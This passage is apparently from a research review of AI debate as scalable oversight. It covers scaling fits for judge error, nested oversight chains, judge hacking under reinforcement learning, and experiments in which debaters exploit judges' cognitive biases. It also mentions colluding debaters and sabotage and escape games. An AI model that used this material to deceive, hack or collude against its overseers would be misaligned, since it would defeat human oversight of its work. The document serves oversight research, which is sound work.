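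Engels and colleagues acknowledge several limits that affect this line. One is that they prompted models to act deceptively instead of training them to, partly because outsiders can't retrain many of the commercial models. This may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* supports this concern, suggesting that debaters trained to win will learn to hack the judge unless something restricts them.

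Engels and colleagues assume that both debaters argue in earnest, but say that advanced models could cooperate to deceive the judge. Their scoring method could detect this in principle, because a colluding pair would get a higher rating. But a rating measured on competing pairs does not show how well a colluding pair would do. Engels and colleagues also point out that models may argue some positions better than others for reasons unrelated to truth.

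Chatbot Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability, because people vote for answers they like. Engels and colleagues suspect that some models are rated highly for their pleasing style, and use this to explain why a few did worse at the counting game than their ratings suggested. Carro and colleagues, who also used leaderboards to choose a debater stronger than their judges, call the measure limited. They still prefer it to a gap made only by hiding a text from the judge, because it also reflects abilities such as persuasion. Chatbot Arena doesn't rate people, so human judges can't be placed on the horizontal axis. A developer who planned to use them would have to measure their rating as judges directly.

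### Chains of overseers, and the 51.7% figure

If a judge can't supervise a much stronger model, it might supervise a slightly stronger one, which could then supervise the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They divide the gap Δ between the first overseer and the final model into n equal steps, read the ratings for each step off the fitted lines, and multiply the steps' chances of success, because the chain fails if any step fails.

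More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. The trade-off is simplest when both lines rise by one task point per point of general ability. If an overseer has an advantage of A points over an opponent of equal general ability, the chance that the chain succeeds is

P(n) = (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))^(−n)

With A and Δ both equal to 400, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%, so two steps are best. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points.

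If the debaters' line were exactly flat, the first judge would find the strongest debaters no harder to judge than the weakest, so each extra nesting step would only add a chance of failure. Engels and colleagues find that the best number of steps in debate grows with the capability gap, so the line they used must rise slightly.

For a gap of 400 points, one version of the abstract by Engels and colleagues gives the chance of success as 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the sabotage game and 9.4% for the role-played escape. Another version gives 51.4% for debate. A summary of the paper on the website of IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, concludes from these numbers that "Debate looks workable" and that the other games do not.

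That conclusion overlooks the 50% that a judge would achieve by guessing. The chain's 51.7% is only 1.7 percentage points higher, equivalent to a lead of about 12 Elo points. If the chain has two steps, each must succeed about 72% of the time to produce that result, and 72% is better than guessing. But a developer could do almost as well by skipping the chain and tossing a coin over the final question. The other games have different rules and different chances of winning by luck, so comparing their percentages with debate's doesn't show which kind of oversight works best.

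The figure also assumes that no rating levels off. A 400-point gap is wider than the full 274-point range of the listed models, so at least one end of the chain lies outside the data. The later steps would be harder than calculated if judges levelled off while debaters kept improving, and easier if debaters levelled off first. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps, and they warn that in a real chain an early mistake may make later ones more likely. However, they considered only equally spaced steps, and a different spacing might do better.

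The Elo rating formula becomes a problem at larger gaps. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* puts the chance of success in the four games close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, which in debate would make the judge far worse than a coin toss. The formula allows this because it was designed for games such as chess, in which a weak player can lose every time. A reasonable curve for debate would cap the judge's error rate at 50%, unless evidence shows that debaters can mislead a judge more often.

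### A worked example

The choice of curve can matter even when the measurements look simple. Suppose a judge errs in 10% of debates when the debaters are as capable as the judge, and in 16% when they are 300 Elo points more capable. A developer wants to know the error rate at a gap of 800 points.

A straight line rises by 6 points for every 300 points of gap, so it gives 10 + 6 × 800/300 = 26%. The rating formula instead suggests drawing a straight line in log-odds. Using natural logarithms, the log-odds are ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 at the first gap and ln(0.16/0.84) = −1.66 at the second, a rise of 0.54. At 800 they reach

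−2.20 + 0.54 × 800/300 = −0.76

which corresponds to an error of about 32%.

Both forecasts treat the measured errors as exact. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per data set. With that many at each gap, the 95% margin on each error rate is about 6 points. The margin on the difference between the two rates is about 8 points, because both are uncertain. The measured rise of 6 points is within that margin, so the true error may not be rising at all.

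Extrapolation magnifies this uncertainty. On a straight line, the forecast at 800 equals 8/3 of the second measurement minus 5/3 of the first, so a 3-point mistake in the second measurement shifts the forecast by 8 points. The straight-line forecast is 26%, with a range from 7% to 45%. The log-odds line gives a range from about 9% to 70%.

Adding questions would narrow the margin slowly. The developer would need about 1,850 questions at each gap to bring the straight-line margin down to 5 points. Widening the measured range may be more efficient. If the second measurement were taken at a gap of 600 and gave an error of 22%, the same 128 questions would give a margin of about 10 points. These margins cover only random variation in which questions are chosen, and they assume that the straight line is the right curve.

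### Why a good fit does not choose the curve

Many other curves pass exactly through 10% and 16%. An error curve may have a ceiling, because the judge can always guess or because debaters reach the limit of what they can do. It may have a floor, because faulty answer keys produce recorded errors whoever debates. It may also have a break, where the slope changes. For the example above, the consequences are as follows:

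| Curve through 10% at gap 0 and 16% at gap 300 | Error at gap 800 |
|---|---|
| S-shaped, with a ceiling at 18% | 18% |
| Straight line | 26% |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling at 50% | 29% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 32% |
| S-shaped, with a floor at 8% and a ceiling at 50% | 40% |
| Straight line whose slope triples at gap 400 | 42% |

A third measurement halfway between the first two would hardly help. At a gap of 150, all six curves lie between 12.1% and 13.7%. The straight line and the log-odds line differ there by 0.3 percentage points, and measuring the error that precisely would take nearly 50,000 questions. More questions between the first two measurements could never distinguish the straight line from the one that breaks at 400, because the two are identical up to that gap.

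Researchers who forecast the performance of language models face the same problem, even with much cleaner data. Their scaling laws relate a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to its size and the amount of training data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial data set on which two curves of the same form fit almost equally well, both within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the largest training run in the data, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real data sets, estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the one from a standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146.

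Much of the difficulty in fitting a curve comes from floors and ceilings that lie outside the data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports two formulas fitted to the same 117 training runs, with average errors of 0.82% and 1.03%. One formula allows the loss to fall eventually to zero, while the other has a floor of about 0.2. The choice of floor also changes the estimated slope. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls was about 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how low a floor the researchers allowed. They found that the loss fell steeply at first and then gradually, so a curve with a break fitted better than a single curve.

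A curve may even fit much better and still forecast badly. The research organisation METR fitted an exponential curve to growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, using data from 15 leading models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data. This curve had already passed its steepest point in June 2025, and its average squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's. Ge and colleagues cautioned that the two curves had been fitted to different targets and that the data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. Models in 2026 have exceeded the plateau that the S-shaped curve predicted.

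Forecasts for debate can go wrong at an additional step. Engels and colleagues forecast success at a particular task from a general measure of ability, and such relations are often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reviewed existing data on how a language model's performance at specific tasks relates to its general prediction loss. It found that scaling was predictable in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

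One remedy is to report the range of forecasts from every curve that fits about as well as the best one. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that is mathematically guaranteed to find this range, but only for curves of a chosen form, so it would not reveal a break that the form doesn't allow.

A researcher can also test the extrapolation before relying on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends fitting a curve to smaller training runs and checking its prediction against a larger one. A researcher could fit the lines to the models Engels and colleagues used that are rated below 1300, then predict the results of the three models rated above 1300, the highest of which is rated 1377. A correct prediction would support extending the lines by about 100 points, if there were enough questions for a wrong prediction to be noticeable.

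## Does the capability gap itself drive the error?

Each curve in the worked example plots error against the capability gap, which assumes that any two pairings of judge and debaters with the same gap have the same error. Suppose one judge solves 20% of a set of problems alone and its debaters solve 40%, while another judge solves 70% and its debaters solve 90%. Both gaps are 20 points. If the gap alone drives the error, a developer can measure the error of the weaker pairing and rely on the result for the stronger one.

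Researchers usually create a wide capability gap by choosing a weak judge, but a developer using debate on advanced systems would have a wide gap because the debaters are extremely capable. Forecasts for debate depend on substituting the first kind of gap for the second.

### Four possible drivers

Engels and colleagues built the gap into their rating formula, which depends only on the difference between the debaters' rating and the judge's. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that judge hacking, where a model wins by exploiting the judge's systematic mistakes, gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. But the TruthfulQA results showed that judges' and debaters' task ratings don't always rise equally with general ability, so two pairings with the same gap in general ability could have quite different errors.

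Error might depend mainly on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, rather than on the capability gap. If so, a judge that is good at this would still judge accurately when the debaters are strong, and a poor judge would struggle even with weak debaters.

The critic's skill at spotting wrong answers could also be what matters, if judges learn from critics who are better at this than they are. In that case, a debater who is much better than the judge at solving problems but no better at checking solutions would help little.

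Finally, judges may have biases largely unrelated to capability, such as trusting long arguments or clinging to what they already believe. All four explanations could be partly true. To separate them, a researcher needs pairings with similar capability gaps that differ in other ways.

### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues compared five such pairings. One debater, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem and argues for it. The other, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. The consultancy version has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

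They scored the judges by macro-F1. For wrong solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2T/(2T + M + A)

where T is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, M is the number of wrong solutions that it misses, and A is the number of right solutions that it rejects by mistake. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for right solutions. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves all of them makes 26 errors and has a macro-F1 of 0.43. A judge who approves 61 of the right ones and rejects 13 of the wrong ones also makes 26 errors, but has a macro-F1 of 0.66.

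Debate raised macro-F1 clearly in three pairings and made no measurable difference in two:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gap in points | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
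| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |

The gain from debate doesn't consistently rise or fall with the capability gap. Debate helped at the smallest gap and the two largest, but failed at the two in between. The larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing have almost the same gap on the same problems, yet one gained ten times as much as the other.

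That contrast overstates how much the two judges' accuracy in debate differed, because much of the contrast comes from their consultancy scores. The Qwen judge scored 0.69 with consultancy and 0.83 with debate, while the gpt-oss judge scored 0.78 and 0.79. Each score has a 95% margin of about 3 points, so the two debate scores probably differ, but by around 5 points rather than the 13 points between the gains. The smaller difference is the relevant one for extrapolating debate error.

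### What the critic adds

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with their two-part condition. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does unaided, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both parts held in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge or slightly worse, so it could add little to what the judge already knew.

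Samples of correct verdicts were reviewed to see whether the judge had checked claims by working through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, the judge did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

Debate failed only in the two pairings where the critic was not better than its judge at checking solutions. A simpler measure, whether a debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not explain the results because this was true of every debater.

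The most informative test for extrapolation changed the judge but kept the same transcripts. Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, which reduced the capability gap from 8.5 points to zero. The debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about 3.

A judge who checks a good critic's claims plausibly ends up about as accurate as the critic, so improving the judge adds little. In the three successful pairings, judges came within 3 points of the critic's own score. If this holds more widely, debate error would follow critics' ability to spot wrong answers more closely than it follows the capability gap, so researchers should track that ability as questions get harder.

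But these critics had no assigned side to defend, so they gave the verdict they had reached. Most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions rather than invented objections. If a critic were trying to mislead the judge, its statements would no longer reflect what it knows. The finding is therefore weak evidence about error when one debater is determined to deceive.

There were also only five pairings. A random ranking would place the three successful ones above the two unsuccessful ones one time in ten, and the researchers considered more than one possible explanation. Both parts of the condition held or failed together, so the results can't show whether either part is enough alone. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis. They add that the puzzles were much harder than the programming tasks, which makes it difficult to separate the critic's advantage from wider differences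 in capability.

### The judge's discernment against the gap

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the capability gap, although without debate. Wang trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems under the supervision of a judge model. The model in training, called the policy, wrote eight solutions to each problem. The judge scored them without seeing the answer key, and training reinforced the solutions that scored above the group's average. The judges did not change during training.

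The policies became more convincing without becoming noticeably more accurate. With a 3-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen2.5 family, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of its test answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The mistakes were ordinary. For example, one solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. A stronger judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted that solution.

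Wang measured the depth of hacking by taking the wrong answers that a judge would have rejected at the start and estimating the share it accepted late in training. Discernment was the judge's AUC before training, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The judges were mostly ahead of the policies, so the gap in these experiments is the judge's lead over the policy:

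lead = ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)) − ln(a/(1 − a))

where a is the policy's accuracy before training. A larger lead should mean less hacking if the gap is what matters. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the depth of hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the lead. Only the correlation with AUC was clearly different from zero.

This favours the judge's discernment as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the gap. For each policy, the lead is a function of AUC minus a constant, so the two measures rank the judges in the same order. They can disagree only in comparisons between policies, and there were only two policies. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, and Wang concludes that 12 combinations cannot formally separate the explanations.

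Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance are harder to reconcile with the idea that the capability gap drives the error. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. If a larger lead gave more protection, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, the smaller policy had won more than half of the wrong answers at stake after about 26 training steps, while the larger policy needed about 90 against the 7-billion-parameter judge. In the other comparison, the judge with a lead of 1.76 also lasted less time than the judge with a lead of 0.99.

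Discernment did not fully explain the severity of hacking either. Within each model family, hacking was less severe with the larger judge. Across families, judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters came to accept 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers at stake, though the last two had almost the same AUC before training, 0.84 and 0.83.

### A blind test of predictors

A measurement taken before training might make a better horizontal axis than the gap if it could predict how deeply a policy would hack a judge. Wang screened eight candidates on the first eight combinations. The calibration slope, which measures how quickly the chance that an answer is right rises with the judge's score, did best. Its absolute rank correlation with the depth of hacking was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formulas and tested them on three new judges, all supervising the smaller policy.

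AUC ranked the three new judges correctly, while the calibration slope reversed one pair. The average prediction error was 0.10 for AUC and 0.19 for the slope, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a random predictor would rank three judges correctly one time in six, so the test couldn't establish that AUC is better. The slope looked almost perfect on the data used to select it and then lost its advantage on new judges, which illustrates the risk of choosing a predictor because it fits a handful of pairings well.

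The experiment also barely tests the case that matters most for debate, a judge weaker than the models it supervises. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, with 0.6 billion parameters against 1.5 billion, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against 61%). Wang found no sign that the smaller size made hacking worse, but the judge used for comparison had already come to accept 96.5% of the wrong answers in question, which left almost no room for a worse result. The smaller judge also came from a different model family. None of the 12 combinations included a critic, which might have pointed out that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 41.

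### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater throughout and varied the judge. They collected 507 human judgments, but the fall in human error from 58.7% to 42.4% is based on only the 92 participants who each read one debate and answered the question it was about. The other participants took part in consultancy, group discussion, or a version that tested whether the debate helped them with a related question.

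The improvement after debate is encouraging, but the final error rate is only about 1.5 standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. With consultancy, error rose from 48.8% to 51.3%. The two groups ended 9 points apart, or about 1.2 standard errors, and the debate group improved more partly because it started with a higher error rate. The direction of individual changes is more persuasive. After debate, 21% of participants switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. After consultancy, the figures were 20% and 23%, even though confidence rose more than it did after debate.

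Model judges other than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no consistent pattern either. Debate made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at an intermediate gap, since Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to the debater to benefit and the small open models too weak to follow the arguments. People don't fit this explanation easily, because they presumably had the largest gap and still improved. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly and because people differ from models in more than capability. For instance, most of the models had probably been trained on the relevant facts. Without any instructions about what to believe, the five commercial models began with accuracies between 85% and 93%,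 so a debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it.

In another part of the experiment, the error changed greatly even though the debater and judge stayed the same. The researchers instructed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. After the debate, it answered the specific question correctly 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% with the false one. With the false belief, it was slightly less accurate than before the debate. Some of this may be obedience rather than belief, since the prompt told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective, as well as to change its mind if it heard strong reasons. Even so, a plot of error against capability alone would put both results at the same horizontal position.

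### Biases that debaters can exploit

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater's style could sway human judges when the evidence stayed essentially the same. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. In each six-turn debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect before a judge who had not read the story.

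The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular human weakness. The rewritten side kept returning to its opening account of the facts, was wordier than necessary, relied on logical fallacies, or used technical language. They applied each treatment to the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others, and left the opponent's turns unchanged. The final set had 64 manipulated debates and 4 ordinary ones, and each of 369 participants judged one.

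The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. All four had estimated effects between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. With an average effect of this size, a judge who would otherwise err in 40% of debates would err in about 49% if only the dishonest side used the manipulations, and in about 31% if only the honest side did. The effects might partly cancel when two equally skilled debaters both use them, but Liu and colleagues did not test debates of this kind.

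The estimate covers only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it, because the researchers discarded the rest. Manipulations chosen at random might have less effect on people. But the researchers selected these for their effect on models, so a debater that could practise on human judges might find more effective ones.

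Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. A difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories could produce the same result, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

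Judges who said they were familiar with a type of bias followed it as often as other judges, and those who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who did not. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas highly confident judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were more reliable than average. A developer therefore can't assume that more confident verdicts on a new task will be more reliable.

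Biases and the gap may also interact, because a more capable debater may be better at finding biases to exploit. The judge's error could then rise with the gap even though the biases themselves have nothing to do with how capable the judge is. These experiments can't show how fast it would rise, because Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tactics to use.

Combining judges removes some mistakes but not shared biases. When Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Identical models are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so adding more copies corrects few of them.

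### What this does to a fitted curve

Extrapolating debate error from the capability gap alone is unsound. In the programming results from Elasky and colleagues, debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.837 at a gap of zero and 0.833 at a gap of 8.5, which suggests a flat line. The gpt-oss pairing scored 0.787 at a gap of 8.7. No curve that depends only on the gap can pass close to both of the last two points.

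The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the difference between the two pairings' scores. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen judge's score in debate rose slightly to 0.847, while the gpt-oss judge's fell to 0.732. The gpt-oss judge also returned more verdicts that the software could not read, which may explain part of its drop. The two pairings then differed by nearly 12 points at almost the same capability gap, so a forecast made with one prompt may not hold for another.

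Adding more questions would not solve this. With 976 problems, the standard error of each score is already about 1.5 points, and four times as many would halve it, but the difference between judge families would remain. For forecasting how an untested judge will perform, the most important sample size is the number of pairings, which was five in this study. A curve with separate terms for the critic's discernment, the judge's discernment, the judge's habit of checking claims, and the model family would have about as many unknowns as data points.

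A more practical approach is to keep the judge and its instructions fixed and vary the debaters, although the resulting curve would apply only to that judge. The researcher would still need to record how well each debater spots wrong answers, since two debaters that solve the same number of problems may differ in this skill.

If people will give the final verdict, a curve from model judges is a poor substitute for one from human judges, as the results from Carro and colleagues show. After debate, error was 9.6% for GPT-5.2, 21.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Human error was 42.4%, but a curve that rises with the capability gap would have predicted more than 52.5% if people were placed beyond Gemma.

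Measuring people directly takes many judgments. The human result is based on 92, which gives it a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take roughly 2,400 judgments for each debater tested.

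## Does error on easy questions predict error on hard ones?

An error curve measured with a fixed judge applies only to questions about as hard as those in the test. To use debate on harder questions, a developer must also extrapolate e(d, g) over question difficulty. Few debate studies have measured how error changes with difficulty, and the usual measures of difficulty often disagree.

### Ranking questions by difficulty

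Researchers can rank questions by the share of models or people who solve them, the time a skilled person needs, an expert's rating, or the number of reasoning steps in the answer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures, including school grade, expert rating and number of steps. Models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose on every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another. Hase and colleagues also name working time as a sign of difficulty, but did not measure it. Buhl and colleagues described the target tasks for debate in days of human work, so results on the other measures don't translate directly to those tasks.

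Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how thousands of language models had done on them. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with the question as the opponent. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, questions with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models (a rank correlation of 0.49). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was −0.08. Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest of MATH's five levels, which probably weakened the correlation.

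School grade and models' solve rate can rank questions in opposite orders of difficulty. A third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth of its set for models, while an eighth-grade question about the effects of building a dam was in the easiest tenth.

Such disagreements can reverse a trend in debate error. Suppose a judge decides 200 debates on these questions:

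| Type of question | Debates | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Most models solve it, few steps | 20 | 2 |
| Most models solve it, many steps | 80 | 8 |
| Few models solve it, few steps | 80 | 24 |
| Few models solve it, many steps | 20 | 6 |

Error rises from 10% on easy questions to 30% on hard ones when difficulty is measured by solve rate, but falls from 26% to 14% when it is measured by number of steps. A developer who extended each trend by another change of the same size would forecast 50% error using solve rate and 2% using number of steps, from the same verdicts.

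The target questions have no answer key, so we can't compute their solve rate, which seems the natural measure of difficulty. Solve rate also can't distinguish among questions that no model can solve. When Kordi and colleagues tried a more flexible formula with four parameters per question, it put questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

A question that is hard to solve may be easy to judge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own work step by step. The share of steps they checked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. That is a low bar, because the two shares would be equal if a model simply approved every step. Still, the result suggests that a low solve rate may overstate how hard a question is to judge.

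### The selection problem

Ground truth exists only for questions that somebody could check. Whatever makes a question checkable, such as a program that can be run or a passage that can be quoted, probably also helps the judge. The questions used to measure error may therefore differ from the target questions in kind as well as difficulty.

Suppose a judge errs on 10% of questions that have a quick, decisive check and 35% of those that don't, regardless of difficulty. A benchmark made up of the first kind will show a flat line at 10%, even if it includes very hard questions. If 80% of the target questions are of the second kind, the error there will be

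0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35% = 30%

Adding harder questions to the benchmark would never reveal this. Hase and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work. They needed reliable human labels, so their results may not apply to questions that people can almost never label reliably, however much effort they put in, such as unsolved scientific questions.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a similar problem in training AI systems to do research that people struggle to evaluate. One option is to train on tasks that are easier to supervise and trust that performance will transfer to the harder ones. Predictable transfer would remove the need to evaluate the hard tasks, but someone has to evaluate at least some of them to learn whether transfer is predictable.

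Easy questions can also make debate look better than it is. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes experiments in which people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped the project chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions. A low error rate on such questions partly reflects the lack of plausible arguments for the wrong answer. There are more such arguments on harder questions, so error could rise even if the judge reasoned equally well about both.

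### Fitting the gap and difficulty together

A researcher who has varied both the capability gap g and the difficulty d can fit one formula to all the results:

log-odds of error = a + b·g + c·d + k·g·d

Here, a sets the error when g and d are both zero, b is the effect of the gap on the easiest questions, and c is the effect of difficulty when there is no gap. The interaction term, k, measures how much each effect changes as the other variable grows. When k is zero, each added unit of difficulty multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor at every gap. The Rasch model also has no interaction, since it subtracts difficulty from ability. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the Rasch model to language models that grade students' answers.

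If a study varies only one of the two at a time, so that g or d is zero in every debate, the product g·d is always zero, and every value of k fits the data equally well. Suppose the measurements give a = −3, b = 0.2 and c = 0.2, and the developer wants to know the error where g and d are both 4:

| Interaction k | Error at g = 4, d = 0 | Error at g = 0, d = 4 | Error at g = 4, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
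| −0.05 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 10% | 35% |

Leaving out the interaction term doesn't avoid the problem, because that amounts to assuming k = 0.

A few debates with moderate values of both variables would help, but how much they help depends heavily on the values. At g = 1 and d = 1, the researcher would need about 24,000 debates to tell k = 0.05 from zero, even if the other three numbers were known exactly. At g = 2 and d = 2, about 1,100 would be enough, because the interaction has four times the effect.

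The sign of k is hard to guess. It could be positive if capable debaters exploit the extra room for plausible lies on hard questions, or negative if capable critics find flaws that the judge would never have noticed. The five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested don't show which is right, because the harder problems, the puzzles, also had the wider gaps. We can't separate even b from c with these data.

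### Are mistakes on harder questions harder to catch?

Early evidence came from varying model size, not question difficulty. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained five OpenAI models to summarise passages and criticise summaries. People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in fewer than 70% of the best models'. Larger models' answers were harder to criticise, but these models were also better at criticising their own answers, and the second effect was stronger.

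The model's critiques also helped people find flaws that writers had planted in summaries to mislead readers. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the critiques. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think that the favourable trend was fundamental, and said that it might disappear if reinforcement learning were used to train both the answers and the critiques. They also found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between recognising that an answer was flawed and explaining the flaw.

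In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of problem difficulty from that of the model giving the answer. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then had each model check solutions from all 15. They measured difficulty by the average solve rate. On harder problems, checkers rejected more correct solutions but were not consistently better or worse at catching wrong ones. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own working could lead them to reject a correct solution.

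Whether a checker caught a wrong solution depended much more on which model had written it than on how hard the problem was. On the same mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In their wrong solutions, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

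For debate, this suggests fitting separate curves for how often the judge rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. A single error rate mixes the two kinds of error, and the mixture changes with difficulty because debaters are right less often on hard questions.

Zhou and colleagues also found the kind of interaction that k represents. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65% (guessing would give 50%), and on hard problems in the other two subjects, greater ability barely helped. A curve fitted to medium problems would therefore overstate how much a better judge helps on hard ones. However, these experiments did not include a critic, and a good one might have raised the level at which accuracy stopped improving.

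### Training on easy questions

A larger body of research asks whether models trained on easy questions do well on hard ones. Hase and colleagues measured the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data could provide:

(score after easy training − score with no training)/(score after hard training − score with no training)

All three scores are on hard test questions. The share was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. For college-level science questions, training on eighth-grade examples provided 74% of the benefit, and training on third-grade examples provided 57%.

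In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to evaluate solutions, which is closer to a judge's work. The evaluators learned from problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3 of MATH and scored solutions at all five levels. Using an evaluator to choose among 1,024 solutions gave 52.5% accuracy on a 500-problem test. Taking the most common of 256 answers from a model trained on the same levels gave at most 46%. The evaluators helped especially on the hard problems, so some skill at judging transferred from easy problems to hard ones.

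Later results are less encouraging. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six data sets into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and sometimes hurt performance at distant ones. They suggest that earlier studies found more transfer because those studies used human measures of difficulty and only two or three broad levels. The form of training also matters. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that models trained only on the answers to puzzles did much worse on harder versions, while models also trained on written reasoning transferred better.

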